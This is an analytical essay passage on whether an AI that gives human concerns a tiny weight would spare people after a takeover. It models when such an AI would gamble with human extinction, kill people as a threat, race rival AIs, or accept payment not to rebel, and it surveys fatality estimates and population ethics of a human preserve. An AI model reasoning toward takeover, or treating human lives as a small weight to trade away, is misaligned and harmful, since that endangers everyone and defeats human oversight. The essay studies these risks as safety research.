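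In each of these cases the AI values a state of affairs that involves people, and existing people are only one way to bring it about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with niceness, which he describes as giving some weight directly to the preferences of the agents one is dealing with. He points out that a powerful enough utilitarian would also kill everyone to make room for hedonium. Human bodies are not an efficient way to produce any pattern an optimizer might prefer, even one that sounds good.

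Niceness in this sense leaves an AI far fewer shortcuts. Carlsmith imagines a person who wakes up in a peaceful civilization that spends all its resources on paperclips. The person would much rather spend them on something more fun, and has the power to take over. Carlsmith thinks the person should mostly leave the civilization alone. An AI with the same attitude would have no reason to make a simple imitation of humanity, because that would do nothing for the people who had asked it to let them live.

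But an AI that wanted people to have whatever they preferred could achieve this by changing people until they preferred very little. To prevent this, the AI would have to go by the preferences people have before it interferes with them. Carlsmith rejects the extreme view that satisfying preferences is all that matters, partly because some people have sadistic preferences.

### Telling a safe small weight from an unsafe one

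Someone told that an AI cares slightly about people could ask these questions before working out whether the weight it gives to human concerns is above the cut-off.

1. Does the AI care about the people who exist, or only about there being people? If it only wants there to be people, it can replace everyone alive with a version it finds cheaper or more appealing.
2. Who counts? An AI that cares about too many things might spend humanity's share on nematodes or, in an example from *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, on the welfare of teddy bears. One that cares about too few might treat people as most people treat bacteria.
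3. Would a refusal stop it? An AI that is certain people would thank it later may see no point in asking, and after it has edited them it will be right about the thanks.
4. Does anything else in its objective favor a particular kind of person? If so, its weight on leaving people as they are has to be large compared with that other preference, as well as large enough to pay for the delay.
5. What does it do when it can't tell what people want? Leaving them alone is cheap and rarely disastrous, while acting on a best guess could be either very good or very bad.
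6. Can people's values still change, and who steers the change? An AI could do harm by freezing the values of one decade, and also by nudging each generation toward its own tastes.
7. Would it treat people the same way if it had many more options? An AI may serve people well today only because it hasn't yet found anything cheaper that its objective would accept instead.

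## Testing the claim under risk, doubt and conflict

The argument so far has assumed that the AI knows what its choices will lead to and has no opponents. An AI that is still trying to win control of the future faces both uncertainty and opposition. Even if it could satisfy human concerns with a tiny share of its resources after winning, it might sacrifice those concerns beforehand to improve its chances.

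### Gambling with everyone's lives

Suppose the AI gives its share of reachable resources a weight of 1 and human concerns a weight of w. A risky action would raise its expected share by g, but with probability p it would also destroy everything human. The AI expects to lose p·w in human value, so it goes ahead if

g > p·w

If w is one millionth, the AI would accept certain human extinction (p = 1) in exchange for any improvement greater than one in a million in its chance of winning control of everything. An improvement of one in 100,000 would be worth ten times as much to it as the human survival it gave up.

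This AI is generous by the earlier standards. It would wait 5,000 years for people's sake, at a loss of one part in five billion a year, even though a month might be enough.

| Weight on human concerns (w) | Longest delay the AI would accept to save everyone | Improvement in its chance of winning for which it would kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 months | More than 1 in 10 billion |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5,000 years | More than 1 in a million |
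| 10⁻³ | 5 million years | More than 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | Over 500 million years | More than 1 in 10 |

The two columns differ so much because a delay removes a small fraction of the resources the AI is already sure of getting, while a struggle for control puts all of them at risk. An AI with a real chance of losing would probably have many options that changed its odds by more than one in a million. People would be safe from it only if the weight were closer to the bottom of the table than to the top.

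Bostrom describes insatiable values in terms of double-or-nothing bets. An agent whose values are linear in resources would stake everything whenever the odds were slightly better than even. Suppose such an AI holds 1/1,024 of reachable resources, gives human concerns a weight of 10⁻⁵, and can make ten such bets in a row, each with a 51% chance of winning. People die if it loses any of them. The AI takes all ten because its expected share rises by about a fifth, and people have about a 1 in 840 chance of surviving. An AI whose rival value grew with the logarithm of its resources would also be insatiable, but it would refuse even the first bet because no doubling could make up for ending with nothing.

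A reweighted AI has a little less reason to gamble than an AI with alien goals. It shares every human value, so it wouldn't regard a future run by people as worthless. If people would achieve 90% of what the AI could achieve by its own standards, winning control is worth only a tenth as much to it as it would be if they achieved nothing. At w = one millionth, it would then need an improvement of one in 100,000 in its chance of winning control before it killed everyone. This helps a lot only if people would use the universe almost as the AI would.

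Human planners face a similar choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for the faster growth that transformative AI might bring. With fairly strong risk aversion, which makes the value of consumption bounded, the planner would accept an immediate risk of at most about 0.0028%, or one in 36,000. With weaker risk aversion, value is unbounded and the planner accepts far more. A more patient population also accepts more risk because it cares more about future growth. A planner with ordinary human values could therefore choose to risk extinction if the possible gain were large enough and its value kept rising with its size.

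### Whether risk aversion protects people

An AI gambles less readily if its utility rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Suppose the AI maximizes the expected square root of the total, with w still at one millionth, and has an even chance of winning if it spares people. Sparing them is then a kind of insurance, because if the AI loses, the total is 10⁻⁶, whose square root is 10⁻³. The AI would now kill everyone only if doing so improved its chance of winning by more than one in 2,000, which is 500 times the earlier threshold.

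The insurance is worth little to an AI that expects to win anyway. If its chance of winning is already 99.9%, the threshold falls back to about 1.5 in a million.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose in *Risk-Averse AIs* that companies train AIs to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility. Such an AI would take $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. If it turned out to be misaligned, people could pay it not to rebel. Forethought compares how much people would have to offer different AIs not to attempt a takeover that has a 50% chance of success. A risk-neutral AI would require more than half the universe. An AI with square-root utility would settle for slightly more than a quarter, and one whose wants satiated at the scale of one star would settle for less than a star.

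Those prices apply only if the AI trusts people to pay. An AI with a 99% chance of taking over and a 98% chance of receiving what people promised would still rebel, however little it wanted. Forethought accepts that the approach won't work on AIs that are almost certain to succeed if they rebel, though it should work on earlier and weaker ones.

A large enough penalty for harming people would remove the incentive. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an AI that compares confronting humans with leaving them in charge. If its objective includes an enormous penalty for harming people, it never confronts them, however likely they are to shut it down. In this report's terms, that AI's w is well above 1. The optimistic argument was attractive because it seemed to work even for a w of a millionth or less.

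### Making sure

An AI can have a goal that takes few resources to achieve, yet never be certain that it has achieved it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants only for a particular car to be red. It could keep spending energy to check the color, and build defenses so that nobody could ever paint the car blue. If it wanted the car to stay red until the end of time, it would have to consider aliens who might arrive millions of years from now.

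Suppose a red car is worth 1 to the AI, and using x units of resources on checks and defenses reduces the chance of failure to e^(−x/d), where d is the amount needed to divide that chance by e. After 37d units, the chance of failure is about 10⁻¹⁶. But the next unit still helps slightly, and an AI with no other wants has no other use for it, so it would devote the whole reachable universe to protecting one car.

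A rival insatiable component would stop this. Suppose the car has a weight of w and the AI also values something at λ per unit of resources. The equation is then the same as for the human share, and spending on certainty stops at

x = d · ln(w/(dλ))

If d is one star out of 10²², w is one millionth and λ is 1, the AI stops spending stars on guards at 37. After that, a star adds more value when spent on the rival component than on more guards. People get no more as a result, because the stars that would have gone to guards go to the rival component instead.

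Using resources to gain certainty doesn't by itself threaten people's share much. Even if the chance of failure fell only in inverse proportion to the number of stars used, which is far slower than exponential decay, the last of 10²² stars would reduce that chance by about 10⁻⁴⁴. An AI that gave human concerns almost any weight would rather let people have that star.

The danger is greater if the AI is unsure what people will do. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that someone will eventually repaint the car. If the AI values people at less than a billionth of the car, it would kill them rather than accept that chance, even though it has no other use for Earth. The gamble inequality applies here too, with g equal to one in a billion. An AI that only wanted a red car would at least have plenty of spare resources to guard the car from people instead of killing them.

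The same formula limits how carefully a reweighted AI checks on people's welfare. If becoming certain about their welfare takes a lot of resources, with d at one trillionth of the total, an AI with a weight of one millionth would stop checking while there was still a one in a million chance that something had gone badly wrong for them. That seems tolerable, but at a weight of 10⁻¹¹ the remaining chance would be 10%.

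### Settling for good enough

An AI that satisfices might avoid these problems. It accepts any plan whose expected result meets a fixed standard and doesn't look for a better one. Satisficing is different from having satiable values. An AI that maximizes a satiable value still prefers a 99.9999% chance of a red car to a 99% chance, while a satisficer with a standard of 99% would accept either.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that satisficing is unstable, because building a maximizer is also good enough. A very lazy person who could create hardworking genies might find that the easiest way to get anything done. A satisficing AI might similarly build a tireless successor or rewrite its own code.

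This shows only that a satisficer could build a maximizer, not that it would. The standard alone doesn't determine which acceptable plan it picks. A satisficer that picked the acceptable plan with the fewest side effects might paint the car and stop. But building a maximizer even once would be a mistake, and if the AI delegated thousands of tasks, with a one in a thousand chance of creating a maximizer each time, it would almost certainly create one eventually.

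The effect on people then depends on the successor's values. A maximizer with a reweighted objective has a good reason to give its successors the same weights, since a successor with different weights would do worse by the maximizer's standards. A satisficer has less reason to be careful about its successor's values. If its standard covered only the car, a successor with no concern for people would meet it.

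Yudkowsky also argues that companies have a commercial reason to build tenacious AIs, because an AI that isn't tenacious will be worse at problems like curing cancer and therefore less profitable. If OpenAI's system escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a startup would continue. So even a stable satisficer would protect people only until someone built an AI that wanted more.

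### War between AIs

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he thinks war between powerful AI systems is a more likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover than indifference, and the most likely reason overall. An AI that moves a few days faster barely changes the total that all AIs can eventually reach, but it may get a much larger share.

Suppose two AIs have industries of equal size that double every nine days, and they end up dividing the universe in proportion to their industries. If one pauses for two days to protect people, its share falls from 50% to 46%. If it pauses for a month, the other's industry grows to ten times the size of its own, and its share falls to 9%.

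If an unopposed AI delays for a month, it loses 17 trillionths of the resources it could reach, so the weight on human concerns needed to justify the delay is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. Against an equal competitor, it loses 41%, and the weight needed rises to 0.41, about 24 billion times as large.

If the second AI's factories ruin the climate anyway, the first AI's pause saves no one. Suppose both AIs give human concerns a weight of one millionth. Both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, since each would still get half the universe and people would live. But each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the AIs could escape it only if they could make and enforce an agreement.

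One participant in the exchange thought that AIs could split the universe among themselves and leave humanity out of the negotiations. Another replied that coordination is hard for game-theoretic reasons, which apply to AIs as much as to people. A third pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly while they conquered everyone else. If the AIs that reached a settlement all cared slightly about people, they would probably set aside a habitat for humanity, since it would need only a negligible share of the universe. The period before any settlement is more dangerous.

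Soares thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage, so he doesn't expect long fights over resources. If he is right, the outcome depends less on competition and more on the winner's values.

Christiano's second reason is that an AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might threaten people to get them to back down and then carry out the threats, or might decide it can't be sure people are harmless while they are alive. His third is that an AI might want something other than more resources. For example, it might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data center, be in a hurry to colonize space, or just dislike humans. He thinks people are more likely to be killed for any one of these three reasons than by an AI that doesn't care about them at all and kills them incidentally for resources.

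A reweighted AI isn't indifferent to people, by definition. That removes the cause Christiano considers least likely, but it does much less to address the other three.

### People as a threat

Soares argues that even a secure AI would have a reason to kill people, because a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious opponent. He expects taking people apart to be easier than monitoring them well enough to catch every attempt, especially when they would be trying to evade detection.

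Another participant replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human without using much more energy than the humans' own bodies do. This seems right as far as resources go. Ten police per person, each using as much power as a human body, would need 8 terawatts, about 0.005% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Others suggested that the AI could confiscate all the advanced computer chips, or destroy human technology and leave people alive. Destroying the technology would probably kill most people anyway, since they depend on global supply chains for food.

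Policing would also have to work almost perfectly. Christiano estimates that a moderately advanced civilization could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to much less than one in a billion by spending much less than a trillionth of its resources. If "serious trouble" meant losing everything, an AI that gave human concerns a weight of one millionth would accept a remaining risk of one in a billion, but one that gave them a weight of 10⁻¹⁰ would not. The second AI would accept a six-month delay for people's sake but would still kill them to eliminate that risk.

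Soares's argument is strongest before the AI has built its police, when people still have armies and data centers and the AI may have few robots. If people had even a 1% chance of defeating the AI, and killing them would remove that risk, the AI would spare them only if it valued them at more than a hundredth of everything.

Killing people may not improve an AI's chances, though. Ryan Greenblatt, who made Redwood Research's fatality estimates, pointed out in the discussion of them that human coups usually kill a small part of the population, and that avoiding bloodshed is often the best strategy for those who seize power. Critics replied that coup leaders want people to rule over and can face sanctions for a massacre, while an AI has neither concern. Greenblatt answered with the example of AI 2027, a well-known fictional account of a takeover. In that story the AI gains control gradually,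 and mass killing at any earlier stage would only have provoked a stronger response.

Another critic worried that an AI could start a nuclear war if it had enough robots and factories to rebuild afterward. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. Such plans are more appealing when there are several hostile AIs, because each has a reason to strike before another does.

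Trade might also prevent conflict. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned superintelligence that is stronger than humans and can either trade with them or steal from them. Under some conditions, a patient AI pays people in advance for the goods it would otherwise steal. People then live above subsistence, and the AI doesn't have to look elsewhere for what it needs. This gives an AI that doesn't care about people a reason to leave them alive, but only while they produce something it couldn't easily make itself. They are most likely to do so early in a takeover, when the AI is also most tempted to fight.

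### How likely people are to die

In 2023, Christiano thought the probability that an AI takeover would lead to billions of deaths was closer to 50% than to 99%. Another participant in the same exchange, apparently Greenblatt, first estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two in three chance that nobody would survive. He later lowered the 50% to about 20%, and gave a 40% chance that more than half of people would die.

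Greenblatt published a more detailed estimate with Redwood Research in September 2025. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at about 25%. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into extremely different people. He emphasizes that the numbers are rough guesses.

| Cause of death | Share of people killed, or chance of many deaths | Chance of extinction |
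|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 30% of people on average | 15% |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if growth doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The estimate for industrial growth depends on how much AIs care about keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motivation to do so, either because of their own values or because someone else, such as an alien civilization, would give them something in return. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. An AI might be impatient or in a race, or might never get around to something so minor.

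If we adapt these estimates to an AI that certainly cares slightly about people, the average share of people killed by industrial growth falls from about 30% to 20% or a little less, but the figures for the other two causes hardly change. Multiplying the chances of surviving each cause implies an expected death rate of around 40%, only about ten percentage points lower than the 50% for AIs in general. An AI that cared much more would be safer, and Greenblatt gives a 30% chance of motivations above one part in a thousand.

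In later comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill most people from 25% to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. He also gave a 35% chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to use more than one part in ten billion of their resources to keep people alive. That share is several times what a month's delay would require, but far too little to restrain an AI that was still fighting for control.

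In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 that an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely. He argued that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, power grids and armies keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Levin compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

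Levin gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a few people in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Levin then derives expected deaths of about 89% if there is a takeover. That figure seems to require that none of the 63% are takeovers. If an AI took over and killed almost nobody in even a third of those cases, expected deaths given a takeover would fall below 60%. The 89% figure therefore largely excludes the outcome that the optimistic argument predicts.

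Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would weigh galaxies against human lives at all. Levin thinks that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and that a more powerful AI might do the same even if this greatly harmed its own interests. An AI could also fail people through ordinary neglect. Greenblatt observes that human organizations almost never pursue extremely low-priority goals well, even when those goals need extremely few resources, unless the goals resemble something the organizations are already doing.

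## Counting what is lost when the surplus goes elsewhere

Suppose people survive the AI's rise, keep a share of resources that meets all their needs, and live as they choose. The AI puts the rest of the reachable universe toward the component of human values it favors. Nobody in this future is hungry or oppressed, so the loss consists of valuable things that could have existed but don't. Depending on the theory of value, that loss ranges from trivial to nearly total.

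### Putting a number on a future

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a scale for comparing such futures, on which extinction has a value of 0 and the best future humanity could realistically reach has a value of 1. They place other futures on the scale by comparing them with gambles between those two outcomes. If a future is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best one and a 70% chance of extinction, its value is 0.3.

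Their main test case, which they call common-sense utopia, has a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. This is close to what optimists hope a reweighted AI would leave people. If it lasted a billion years and each person lived for a hundred years, 10¹⁸ people would enjoy it, roughly ten million times as many as have ever lived.

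Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) appeals to the intuition that no future is good enough to justify giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and painless extinction otherwise. On the scale above, this shows only that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.001. Someone who valued it at 0.8 would also have to choose it over a 79% chance of the best future and a 21% chance of extinction. Many people probably would, but that is a much stronger commitment.

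### Bounded and linear theories

Suppose s star systems full of flourishing people have a value of s/(s + K) under a bounded theory, so that K systems have half the maximum value. The table compares this theory, for two choices of K, with one that is linear in resources. It assumes that there are 10²² reachable stars in 20 billion galaxies and that the AI's surplus contains nothing good or bad.

| What people keep | Bounded, K = one star system | Bounded, K = one galaxy | Linear |
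|---|---|---|---|
| The Solar System | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻²² |
| 1,000 star systems | 0.999 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| The Milky Way | Almost exactly 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If K is one star system, leaving people a thousand systems instead of only the Solar System removes most of the loss. An AI would lose no more by leaving them that many than by delaying its settlement of the universe by about a sixtieth of a second. If K is a galaxy, a small preserve rates almost the same under a bounded theory as under a linear one.

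On the linear theory, the loss is almost total even if people keep the whole Milky Way. *How big is the cosmic endowment* quotes Bostrom's illustration of the scale. If one teardrop stood for all the happiness in a life, the happiness of everyone who could live would fill Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

But a reweighted AI shares every human value, so what it does with the surplus may still be valuable. If it favors happy lives, a total utilitarian might be pleased with the result. If the AI's preferred kind of life yields 70% as much happiness per unit of resources as the best kind, the total utilitarian loses only 30% of the possible value. If the AI instead favors scientific knowledge, which total utilitarians value only for its effect on well-being, they lose almost all of it. People value knowledge too, so the AI could cause this loss without having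 any alien goals.

Even an AI that favors happiness could miss most of its value if the best experiences are far better than nearly all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is likely. They cite a survey in which over half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. *Beyond Existential Risk* examines the stronger claim that the best uses of resources are more than a thousand times better than other likely uses, but takes no position on it. People perceive light and sound roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their physical intensity, and pleasure may behave similarly.

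It also warns against concluding that an AI would create nothing of value just because almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost every arrangement of car parts is worthless too, but General Motors still makes working cars. An AI trying to create happiness would at least be aiming in the right direction.

### Whether a maximum makes a good future easy

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded theories are nearly as demanding as linear ones. If a theory's maximum applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilizations, humanity can add only a tiny amount to a very large total. The value of what humanity adds is then almost linear, because a small section of a curve is almost straight. For example, if aliens already used 10³⁰ star systems well, the value of each system humanity added would vary by only about two parts in 100 million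 between the first and the last. Keeping the Solar System would again secure only about 10⁻²² of what humanity could have contributed.

Someone could instead apply the maximum to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a theory can favor one option even when another gives the universe as a whole at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. That is a flaw in a theory of what is best overall, but this version better fits the intuition that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal, because people who hold it are presumably thinking about humanity's future rather than civilizations in other galaxies.

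Such a theory also has to combine good things with bad ones. Suppose it scores x star systems of flourishing as x/(x + 1), scores y systems of suffering as y/(y + 1), and subtracts the second score from the first. If civilization fills all 10²² systems and only one contains suffering, the total is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which is about $400 trillion, would be four millionths of a cent. If suffering has no maximum and each system of it subtracts a full point, one system cancels everything good in the universe.

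The alternative is to subtract bad from good first and then apply the curve to the result, which makes a little suffering tolerable. But then a million galaxies of suffering, balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would have a total value of 0, and adding one utopian star system would raise the total to 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible. They add that if suffering has no maximum, a small chance of a terrible future could make extinction preferable to survival.

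Their argument gives good reason to doubt that most futures are close to the best, but it is less informative about how much is lost by confining people to a small share. A bounded theory that scores good and bad separately is strict because of how it counts suffering, and stars that are unused or used pointlessly contain none. On this theory, people in a peaceful Solar System surrounded by unfeeling machinery would be no worse off than if the machinery did not exist.

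The contents of the surplus matter much more. If the AI filled it with minds and one part in a billion went to minds that suffer, those minds would take up ten trillion star systems. A reweighted AI would prefer to avoid this, but it might not if prevention slowed its favored component and it gave suffering a low enough weight. No improvement in people's own lives could then make up for the suffering.

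Forethought also suggests that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, so that one very low factor makes the total value low. Six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. If people in a preserve scored 0.1 on influence over the wider universe and 1 on the other five factors, the product would be 0.1 and the average 0.85. Multiplying seems right for something like severe depression, which can spoil an otherwise excellent life. It seems less convincing for influence over the universe, which nobody has today and few people miss.

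### Variety and near-duplicate lives

An AI that favored happy lives would probably find the life that produced the most happiness per unit of resources and copy it. Total utilitarians should approve of this. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which comes out of work with Christian Tarsney, MacAskill compares a world of many different excellent lives with one where everybody is a copy of the happiest of them. Most theories rank the world of copies higher because it has higher total and average well-being and is perfectly equal, but MacAskill thinks the varied world is better.

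In his theory, possible kinds of experience form a landscape in which similar kinds lie close together. A good experience adds value at its own point and at nearby ones, but the value at each point can only approach a maximum. As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 unrelated kinds of experience, each worth x/(x + 1), where x is the amount of happiness of that kind. A thousand units of happiness are then worth 0.999 if they are all of one kind, and 500 if there is one unit of each kind.

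In the full theory, copies lose value much more slowly. A second blissful mind identical to the first is worth almost as much, and only when there are enormous numbers of near-duplicates does another one add little. Each kind of experience also covers only a minuscule part of the landscape, so even infinitely many copies would fall far short of the maximum.

This changes how bad it is for an AI to fill the universe with one kind of happy life. In every case in the table, people keep a flourishing Solar System and the surplus contains no suffering.

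| What the surplus contains | Bounded, K = one star system | Total utilitarianism | Saturation View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing of value | Half lost | Almost everything lost | Almost everything lost |
| Copies of the happiest possible life | Almost nothing lost | Almost nothing lost | Almost everything lost |
| A very wide range of happy lives | Almost nothing lost | Some lost, if they are less efficient | Possibly little lost |

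The Saturation View puts an upper limit on total value, but people in a small preserve would still fall well short of it because their lives would cover too little of the range of possible lives. In his responses to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill says that even a universe of joyful, highly varied lives descended from humans could miss most possible value if it contained no AI-like or alien forms of life.

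Elliott Thornley objects that replacing the copies with more varied lives makes some lives worse and none better, so it is hard to see who gains. MacAskill replies that the same reasoning would rule out any value in nature or art beyond what they do for people. He also points out that few people would want an extremely long life that repeated their single best moment, even if they never got bored. Someone who thinks separate lives differ morally from moments in one life can reject that comparison. MacAskill accepts that people who don't share the starting intuition probably won't find the theory persuasive.

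Another difficulty is that the value of a new life depends on who else exists, so it might matter whether very similar people lived in ancient Egypt or live in another galaxy. MacAskill thinks this rarely affects ordinary choices, because two small populations hardly ever cover the same part of the landscape. But a reader points out that an infinite and sufficiently varied universe would already contain every possible experience infinitely many times, so nothing anyone did could add value.

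MacAskill's draft accepts that this may be our universe. It suggests counting with a number system that includes infinitesimals, so that another happy life would still be a tiny improvement. Outcomes could then still be ranked from better to worse, but the loss of the surplus would be infinitesimal, and so would the loss from human extinction.

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection concerns suffering. If suffering saturates as happiness does, then once there is enough of one kind, more of it hardly counts. Adding any amount of similar suffering could then be an improvement if it came with one life barely worth living. He replies that similar problems arise for any theory that combines a limit on badness with maximizing expected value. Without the limit, the theory would again favor sacrificing an almost certain utopia to avoid a minuscule chance of even greater suffering. Neither option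 seems acceptable, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the theory's conclusions about universes full of copies.

### Giving each theory its own galaxies

People who hold different theories might not have to settle which is right. Forethought describes a future in which people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and total utilitarians use all the other reachable galaxies. Bostrom suggested much the same thing in *Superintelligence* (2014), where nearly all of the accessible universe becomes hedonium and people keep a small preserve, perhaps the Milky Way.

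Both groups get almost everything they could want. The utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion. If one star system gets the other group halfway to its maximum, a galaxy of 500 billion systems brings it within two parts in a trillion of that maximum.

Two linear groups can't do this. If each controls half of the universe and uses it as it likes, each gets half of its maximum, and any extra galaxy for one is a loss for the other. They could do better only with a hybrid good that both valued highly. If one arrangement achieved 60% of the maximum by both standards, using it everywhere would raise each group from 50% to 60%. Even a perfect hybrid would at most double what each gets.

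Having similar values doesn't necessarily make it easier to bargain. Forethought gives the example of two people who both care about worship but follow different gods. Either could probably strike a better bargain with an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods in one act. People and a reweighted AI could be in the same position if both wanted the universe full of happy minds but disagreed about what kind.

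Some differences make trade easier even between linear groups. One group may want resources soon while another is happy to wait, or one may accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A group could also try to get more than trade would give it by threatening to create suffering unless others handed over resources. Carrying out even a few of these threats could be disastrous on the theories with a separate score for suffering.

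People also need something to trade, because an AI that already controls everything can ignore their offers. It would split the galaxies only if its own objective favored doing so. A reweighted AI above the cut-off weight would make a similar split without negotiation, but people with linear values of their own would get almost nothing they wanted from the surplus.

### Goods that everyone values a little

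Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a kind of trade that can work much better between linear groups. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, which only they value, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

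Suppose n parties own equal shares of all resources, and each values a shared good at a fraction s of its private one. If they all switch to the shared good, each gets n × s times as much value as before. Two parties therefore gain only if s is above one half, and they can at most double what they have. If the shares are unequal, a party that owns a fraction f of all resources agrees to switch only if s is greater than f. An AI with 99.99% of the universe would agree only if it valued the shared good almost as much as its private one.

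Shared goods are therefore unlikely to change what a single reweighted AI does with the surplus, but they could matter a lot if there were many such AIs. By definition, they would all value human flourishing to some extent, even if one mainly wanted knowledge and another beauty. If a thousand AIs each valued flourishing a hundredth as much as their favorite good, they would each get ten times as much value by their own standards if they all switched to flourishing.

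Each AI would do better still if the others switched and it didn't. Today, governments use taxes to get around this problem. Forethought had hoped that superintelligent parties could write voluntary contracts instead, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. A party might even change its values so that it no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to contribute.

The parties may also settle on something narrower than universal flourishing. Suppose one billion of ten billion people are nationalists who value benefits to their nation at 0.01 of their private good and universal flourishing at 0.0001. For them, cooperating with a billion fellow nationalists is worth ten times as much as cooperating with everyone. A group of AIs could likewise prefer a good that they all like and people don't.

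A single AI could have a reason to fund shared goods if it believed similar agents existed far beyond its reach. It might take its own choice as evidence that they would choose the same way. It would place some value on their flourishing civilizations, though none on their private projects, and there might be enormous numbers of these civilizations. Whether this reason applies depends on how the AI makes decisions and how closely it thinks the others resemble it.

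### When nobody knows which theory is right

Someone who is unsure whether value is bounded could average a future's value across theories. Forethought considers one theory in which neither goodness nor badness has a limit, one in which only goodness does, and one in which both do. In its illustration, common-sense utopia is worth about 0.0001 on the first theory and 0.8 on each of the other two. With equal confidence in each theory, the average is 0.53. Losing the surplus would then be about as bad as taking a gamble with a 47% chance of extinction and a 53% chance of the best future.

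That result depends on treating the best future as equally good on every theory. Around the 1920s, astronomers learned that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On this scale, the discovery should have made the unbounded theory over a billion times less influential in choices of a fixed size. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd. They favor scales on which more is at stake if the unbounded theory is true, which makes losing the surplus much worse.

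Wei Dai reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2014 by imagining a trade that depends on the size of the universe. Suppose a total utilitarian and an egoist don't know whether the universe can support only about 10¹²⁰ computational operations or vastly more. The utilitarian would gladly agree to pay the egoist $1 million if the universe is small in return for $100,000 if it is large. Each dollar could do so much more good in the large universe that the difference between the payments would hardly matter.

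Dai applied this to a person who is unsure what to value. The part of them that cares about scale would have traded away its influence in small universes for more influence in large ones. Since the actual universe now looks small, the person should perhaps behave as if that trade had happened and care little about the lost surplus.

Nobody made the trade, though, and *Beyond Astronomical Waste* notes that a total utilitarian may not accept that it is binding. It is also unclear whether someone unsure between moral theories should treat them as negotiators at all. Yet without trades between the theories, that person may choose options that every theory they take seriously ranks below some alternative. In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge a similar argument that unbounded theories would be better served by having most of their influence in universes where more value can be created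 than in this one, and should have very little influence here.

### Life in a small preserve

Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "cosmic-scale tragedy" if humanity ends up with only a millionth or a billionth of the universe. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they say confining people to a terrarium would waste a universe they could have filled with love and laughter. Bostrom described the same kind of waste in 2003 as suns heating empty rooms. *Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if an AI leaves a nearly worthless future, even if it conserves humans as people have conserved giant pandas.

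Most people probably care much more about survival than about a larger civilization. Forethought says most people don't want a larger civilization for its own sake, since more settled galaxies wouldn't make anyone already alive better off. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports straw polls in which people were generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. The polls are weak evidence because they were informal and asked about people's own lives. Fear of death could explain the answers, which don't show how people would compare a preserve with a settled universe.

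The two positions are also less opposed than they sound. Someone can mourn the lost galaxies and still much prefer a preserve to extinction. The positions would conflict only if the choice were between a guaranteed preserve and a gamble on everything. On the linear theory in the table above, a one-in-a-billion chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed Solar System. Most people would refuse that gamble, and calling confinement a tragedy does not commit Yudkowsky and Soares to taking it.

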